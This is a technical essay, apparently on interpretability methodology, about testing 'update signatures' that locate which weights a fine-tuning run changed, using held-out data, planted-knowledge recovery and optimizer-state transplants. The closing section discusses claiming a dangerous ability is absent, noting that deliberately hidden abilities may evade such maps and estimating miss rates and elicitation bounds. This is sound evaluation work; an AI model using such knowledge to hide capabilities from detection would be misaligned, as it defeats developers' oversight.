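*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* shows how much a check on new data can change a result. For each weight, a language model wrote up to 100 short programs to describe when the weight matters, and the best one was used as the description. To pass, the description had to account for at least 75% of the effect of removing the weight while covering no more than half of the text. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

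| Model | Same text | One new sample | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

When the descriptions were tested on the text used to write them, 12% of the weights in Pythia-70M seemed interpretable, 30 times as many as in the strictest test. Picking the best of 100 descriptions probably produced many of the false successes. Someone who describes what weights do after examining an update map faces the same risk.

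A researcher might predict from a signature that reverting certain weights will reduce accuracy on additions that involve carrying but not on those that don't. The researcher would write this down, revert the weights and test new problems of both kinds, then compare the results with those from a random mask of the same size.

### Recover a planted location

None of these tests uses a known correct answer. As in the unlearning experiments, Chang and colleagues created one by planting information in known weights. They took 156 sentences about things that had become well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they trained a separate copy of the model, updating only a small random set of weights in the feed-forward layers until it had memorized the sentence. They then measured what share of those weights each localization method found. The five methods ranked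 the same as in the test on memorized passages, which suggests planted information is a reasonable substitute for naturally learned information.

An update signature would pass this version without effort. The frozen weights have a displacement of zero, so even the crudest map finds every planted weight. A fair test has to hide the planted training inside ordinary training:

1. Fine-tune on a mixture of maths and general text. Let the general text update every weight, but let the maths examples update only a random 5%.
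2. Fine-tune another copy on the general text alone, with the same settings.
3. Compute the signature from the difference between the two runs, and count how many of the planted weights it finds.

A mask that selects 5% of the weights would find 5% of the planted ones by chance. Failing this test would be a serious problem for a signature, but passing would be weaker evidence because blocking the maths gradients for most weights creates sharper differences between neighbouring weights than normal training does. Planting the skill in whole rows, and in some layers more than others, would make the test more realistic.

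Weight-sparse models are a harder test because no one chose where their circuits would form. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has only 12 units and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues kept Adam's m and v for all weights during training, including those held at zero. A researcher could therefore fine-tune such a model on the quotation task and check whether the signature ranks those 9 connections highly. A successful result might not carry over to large dense models, where a skill is spread over many more weights.

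### Exchange the optimizer records

Transplants like Xu's can test whether the record in m or v caused what a model learned, because they change the record while keeping the weights fixed. A clear pattern in the record is not enough to establish this.

Truong used transplants to check an experiment that combined two half-trained networks. Each new network took the overall size of its weights from one parent and their direction from the other. In all 40 cases, the new network's solution after further training resembled that of the parent that supplied the direction. A random direction at the same angle had no such effect.

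These networks had started with empty optimizer records. When Truong repeated the experiment with m and v from one parent or the other, the solution still followed the direction of the weights in 79 of 80 cases, so the record did not determine which solution the network reached. But β₂ was 0.98, and most of the transplanted v faded within about 50 steps. A longer-lasting record might have had more influence.

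The record can matter more in the short term. In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026) trained pairs of small networks to reconstruct two noisy signals. Both networks in a pair favoured the same signal and were about equally accurate, but they had reached that point in different ways. Both then received ten updates that favoured the other signal. On a scale from −1 to 1, one network shifted towards the new signal by 0.197 more than its partner when it kept its own v, and by 0.127 less when it had its partner's v. Swapping m changed little. When each network kept its own record, the difference almost disappeared after 500 updates.

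Xu's transplants gave the opposite result. There, m influenced later training and v had hardly any effect, and the same was true in Llama 3.2 1B. Xu's runs differed from each other only in a subtle bias in lists of numbers, which probably left v almost the same, while Takahashi's training histories produced very different values of v.

The length of the later training also matters, because m fades much faster than v. The equation in *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (2026) implies that 43% of a difference in m remains after eight steps at the default settings, if the difference doesn't affect later gradients. The same reasoning gives more than 99% for v, so a short test captures much of m's influence but only the beginning of v's.

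Takahashi and colleagues also found two reasons not to read importance directly from v. First, exchanging v in the first layer alone cut the difference between the networks from 0.191 to 0.012, although that layer held only 5.9% of one network's total v. Second, a small v can result from strong gradients that cancel. In the first layer of that same network, about 94% of the squared size of the two signals' gradients cancelled when Adam combined them. A weight that matters to both tasks in a mixed run can therefore have a low v.

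### How much evidence each decision needs

The cost of a wrong map varies greatly between uses, and so does the evidence worth collecting.

| Decision | Tests to pass |
|---|---|
| Exploring a model | A written claim, a few seeds and one placebo run |
| Choosing weights to train or merge | Better final results than random masks, displacement and a gradient snapshot, over at least five runs, with other abilities checked |
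| Editing a deployed model | All of these, plus grafting and reversion, predictions on new prompts, and attempts to restore what the edit removed |
| Claiming that a dangerous ability is absent | Direct attempts to bring out the ability, including by fine-tuning, with a signature only as additional evidence |

**Exploration** needs little because a wrong map only wastes a researcher's time, provided that the later tests use new data.

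For **training and merging**, a signature should be judged by whether the resulting model is better. A map that reflects the base model more than the task can still be a good choice if it reliably produces better models than the alternatives. Tests with planted locations and transplants add little here, though a developer who plans to continue training should decide whether to keep or reset the optimizer record.

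A localized edit to a deployed model needs to be compared with an edit that ignores location but removes the same amount of the ability, since several localized edits have failed to beat such edits. The tests should be run on the model in its final form. Kum and colleagues found that their map still worked after compression, which is encouraging, but they tried only one strength of each compression method.

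**The absence of a dangerous ability** is the hardest claim to support. An update signature reflects only what one fine-tuning run changed, so an ability from pretraining may leave no trace in it. Even for abilities learned during that run, finding no relevant weights is weak evidence of absence unless the developer knows how often the method misses such abilities.

Developers can estimate a signature's miss rate by planting abilities in models. If a developer trains 20 models with a hidden ability and the signature detects it in 18, the observed miss rate is 10%, but with so few models the true rate could plausibly be as high as 28%. It could be higher still for abilities that someone has deliberately hidden from the method.

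Direct attempts to use the ability give a clearer limit. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1%. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of attempt, so some of the 300 should include further fine-tuning. Takahashi and colleagues trained networks that had nearly equal scores but responded very differently to the next ten updates, so a model that fails a test now may be only a few training steps from passing it.
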